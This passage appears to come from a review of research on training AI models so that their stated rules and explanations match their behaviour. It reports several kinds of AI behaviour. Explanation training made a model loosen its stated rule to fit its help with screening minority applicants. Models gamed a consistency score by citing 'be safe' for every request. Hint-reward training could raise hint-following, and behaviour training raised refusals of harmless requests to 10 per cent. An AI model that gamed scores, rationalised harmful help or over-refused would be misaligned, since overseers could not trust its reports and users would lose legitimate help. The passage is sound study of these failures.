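1. The researchers pair a request with a general question about how the model handles requests of that kind.
2. The model answers the general question with a rule and, separately, responds to the request. It does not see the rule when it writes the response, or the response when it writes the rule.
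3. Eight copies of the original model, each told to take a different ethical outlook, judge whether the response follows the rule. Their average verdict is the consistency score.
4. To train explanations, the researchers hold one response fixed, sample eight rules and reinforce those that score best. To train behaviour, they hold one rule fixed and sample eight responses.

A weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two kinds of training:

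$$L = \lambda L_{\text{behaviour}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{explanation}}.$$

One request asked the model to read university applicants' personal statements and flag those from minority backgrounds who might struggle with the university's "traditional values". The original model agreed to help, even though its rule prohibited promoting discrimination. After behaviour training, it refused. After explanation training, it still agreed, but its rule now prohibited only extreme content such as instructions for suicide or making explosives. None of the eight judges found the original model's rule and response consistent, but all eight did after either type of training.

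To test the rules, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, predicted whether Llama would refuse 400 borderline requests. The accuracies with the rule in this table are calculated from the paper's other figures:

| Training | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule | NSG | Successful attacks in a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 71% | −0.09 | 15% |
| Explanations | 73% | 95% | 0.81 | Below 15% |
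| Behaviour | 79% | 72% | −0.29 | 0.5% |
| Both | Not given | Not given | 0.66 | 3.5% |

Explanation training made the rules far more informative. Behaviour training made the model much safer but lowered NSG, even though Llama's behaviour became slightly easier to predict without a rule, which NSG does not count. Pres and colleagues suggest that the original rules were too vague to train the model towards any specific behaviour, so it moved towards what a reader would expect of any cautious assistant.

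The rise from 73 to 79 per cent is the most direct evidence in the study that behaviour training made the agent itself more interpretable, but it is weak. With 400 requests, the difference has a standard error of about 3 points. Accuracy also rose, to 81.5 per cent, when the researchers rewarded responses that the model judged consistent with its own values, without reference to any stated rule. Matching behaviour to explanations may therefore have contributed nothing to the improvement.

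Behaviour training also raised refusals of harmless requests to 10 per cent, from either 1 or 3 per cent (the paper gives both figures for the original model). General knowledge scores changed by no more than about 2 points. The researchers warn that the method could discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

### Making actions easier to interpret

Persiani and Hellström change an agent's behaviour without using verbal explanations. Their agent has learned several policies, and an observer tries to work out which one it is following. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total future reward the agent expects from action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $P^H(\pi_R \mid s,a)$ be the probability that the observer gives to the agent's true policy $\pi_R$ after seeing that action. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

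$$Q_{\text{leg}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \alpha \log P^H(\pi_R \mid s,a).$$

The second term penalises actions that fit other policies better. Suppose robot A can take a direct route worth 5.0 or a detour worth 4.8. An onlooker would give the true policy a probability of 0.3 after seeing the direct route and 0.8 after seeing the detour. With $\alpha = 1$, the direct route scores $5.0 + \log 0.3 = 3.80$ and the detour scores $4.8 + \log 0.8 = 4.58$, so A takes the detour. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the scores are 4.88 and 4.78, so A takes the direct route.

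In the main experiment, the agent moved through a simulated tunnel and earned a point for each cell of its own colour. If it hit an obstacle, it lost 10 points and the run ended. Cells of three other colours had no effect on its reward, but crossing them made it look as if it was collecting those colours.

| $\alpha$ | Probability given to the true policy | Share of available reward collected | Tunnels completed |
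|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 87% |

An observer who guessed among the four policies would give each a probability of 0.25, so the original behaviour revealed very little. Most of the improvement came by $\alpha = 1$, which lowered both reward and completed tunnels by 4 percentage points. Raising $\alpha$ to 5 added little legibility and caused many more crashes. In some layouts, a high $\alpha$ made the agent avoid other colours so strongly that it missed its own.

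No people took part in this experiment. The observer was a calculation that used the agent's own estimates of $Q$, so the agent could predict exactly how the observer would interpret each action. A person with different expectations might find the detours puzzling and the behaviour less explicable.

### When a score becomes a target

Bashir and colleagues' warning against training on LINT scores also applies to some other scores. When Pres and colleagues rewarded consistency without enough safeguards, models often gave the principle "be safe" for every kind of request. Almost any response can be consistent with that principle, so the explanations scored high but were useless. The researchers had to ask for specific criteria and use judges with conflicting outlooks to prevent this.

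Rewarding a model for its explanations can also make its behaviour worse. In the experiments by Hase and Potts, readers rarely expected a hint to change the model's answer, so these were the main cases where a chain of thought could correct a wrong prediction. Giving these cases extra weight therefore rewarded the model both for mentioning hints and for following them. With a weight of 5, the influence of hints stayed roughly constant in large models, but higher weights could increase it.

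Other results show that training on a score can produce real improvement. The clearest comes from an experiment in which Pres and colleagues taught a model to imitate 100 biased coins, then trained it to state each coin's probability of heads. If the model produces $h$ heads and $t$ tails and states the probability $p$, the score is

$$\frac{h\log p + t\log(1-p)}{h+t}.$$

This score is highest when $p$ equals the share of heads that the model produced, so a vague or convenient answer cannot get the top score. On ten coins not used in training, the fit between stated and actual frequencies ($R^2$) rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained directly on the correct probabilities of the other coins reached 0.62. A single number can describe the behaviour of few agents, but the example suggests that the warning applies most strongly to scores that vague or false explanations can also raise.

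Tests on new material can reveal whether a model has learned a trick. Hase and Potts's hint training worked with hints that the model had not seen in training, and a smaller model trained on one set of exam questions improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets. But the training largely failed with hints against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. The model learned its training examples of this kind perfectly, but its score on new ones rose only from 53 to 57 per cent, while its score for hints in favour of an answer rose from 34 to 72 per cent. Training on hints also did not improve explanations on general questions, nor did training on general questions improve explanations on questions with hints.

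Testing explanations with new readers is as important as testing them with new questions, because a private code between explainer and reader would fail with an independent reader. The CHIVE explanations show why some of the new readers should be strong. The test should also include cases in which the suspected cause had no effect, to catch a model that cites it as the cause every time.

Researchers should choose the test situations before they see the trained explanations. In one of the Self-CTRL tests, Gemini wrote new requests that the model should refuse according to its own rule. The share it refused rose from 36 to 92 per cent after explanation training. But the new rules named more extreme harms, so requests based on them may have been easier to recognise as harmful. The 400 borderline requests did not depend on the rules, which makes the rise in NSG stronger evidence. The situations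 must also include cases on both sides of any rule. When Pres and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, it complied with nearly every request, so the training data could not show when it would refuse, and its rules gave readers little help despite high consistency scores.

After any such training, researchers need to run the agent again and compare its behaviour with the original. If readers without explanations have improved at predicting the agent as much as readers with them, the behaviour has become more predictable, but the explanations have not become more informative. Researchers also need to measure performance separately, using reward or safety for example, because a model that refused every request containing the word "bomb" could pass all the other tests.
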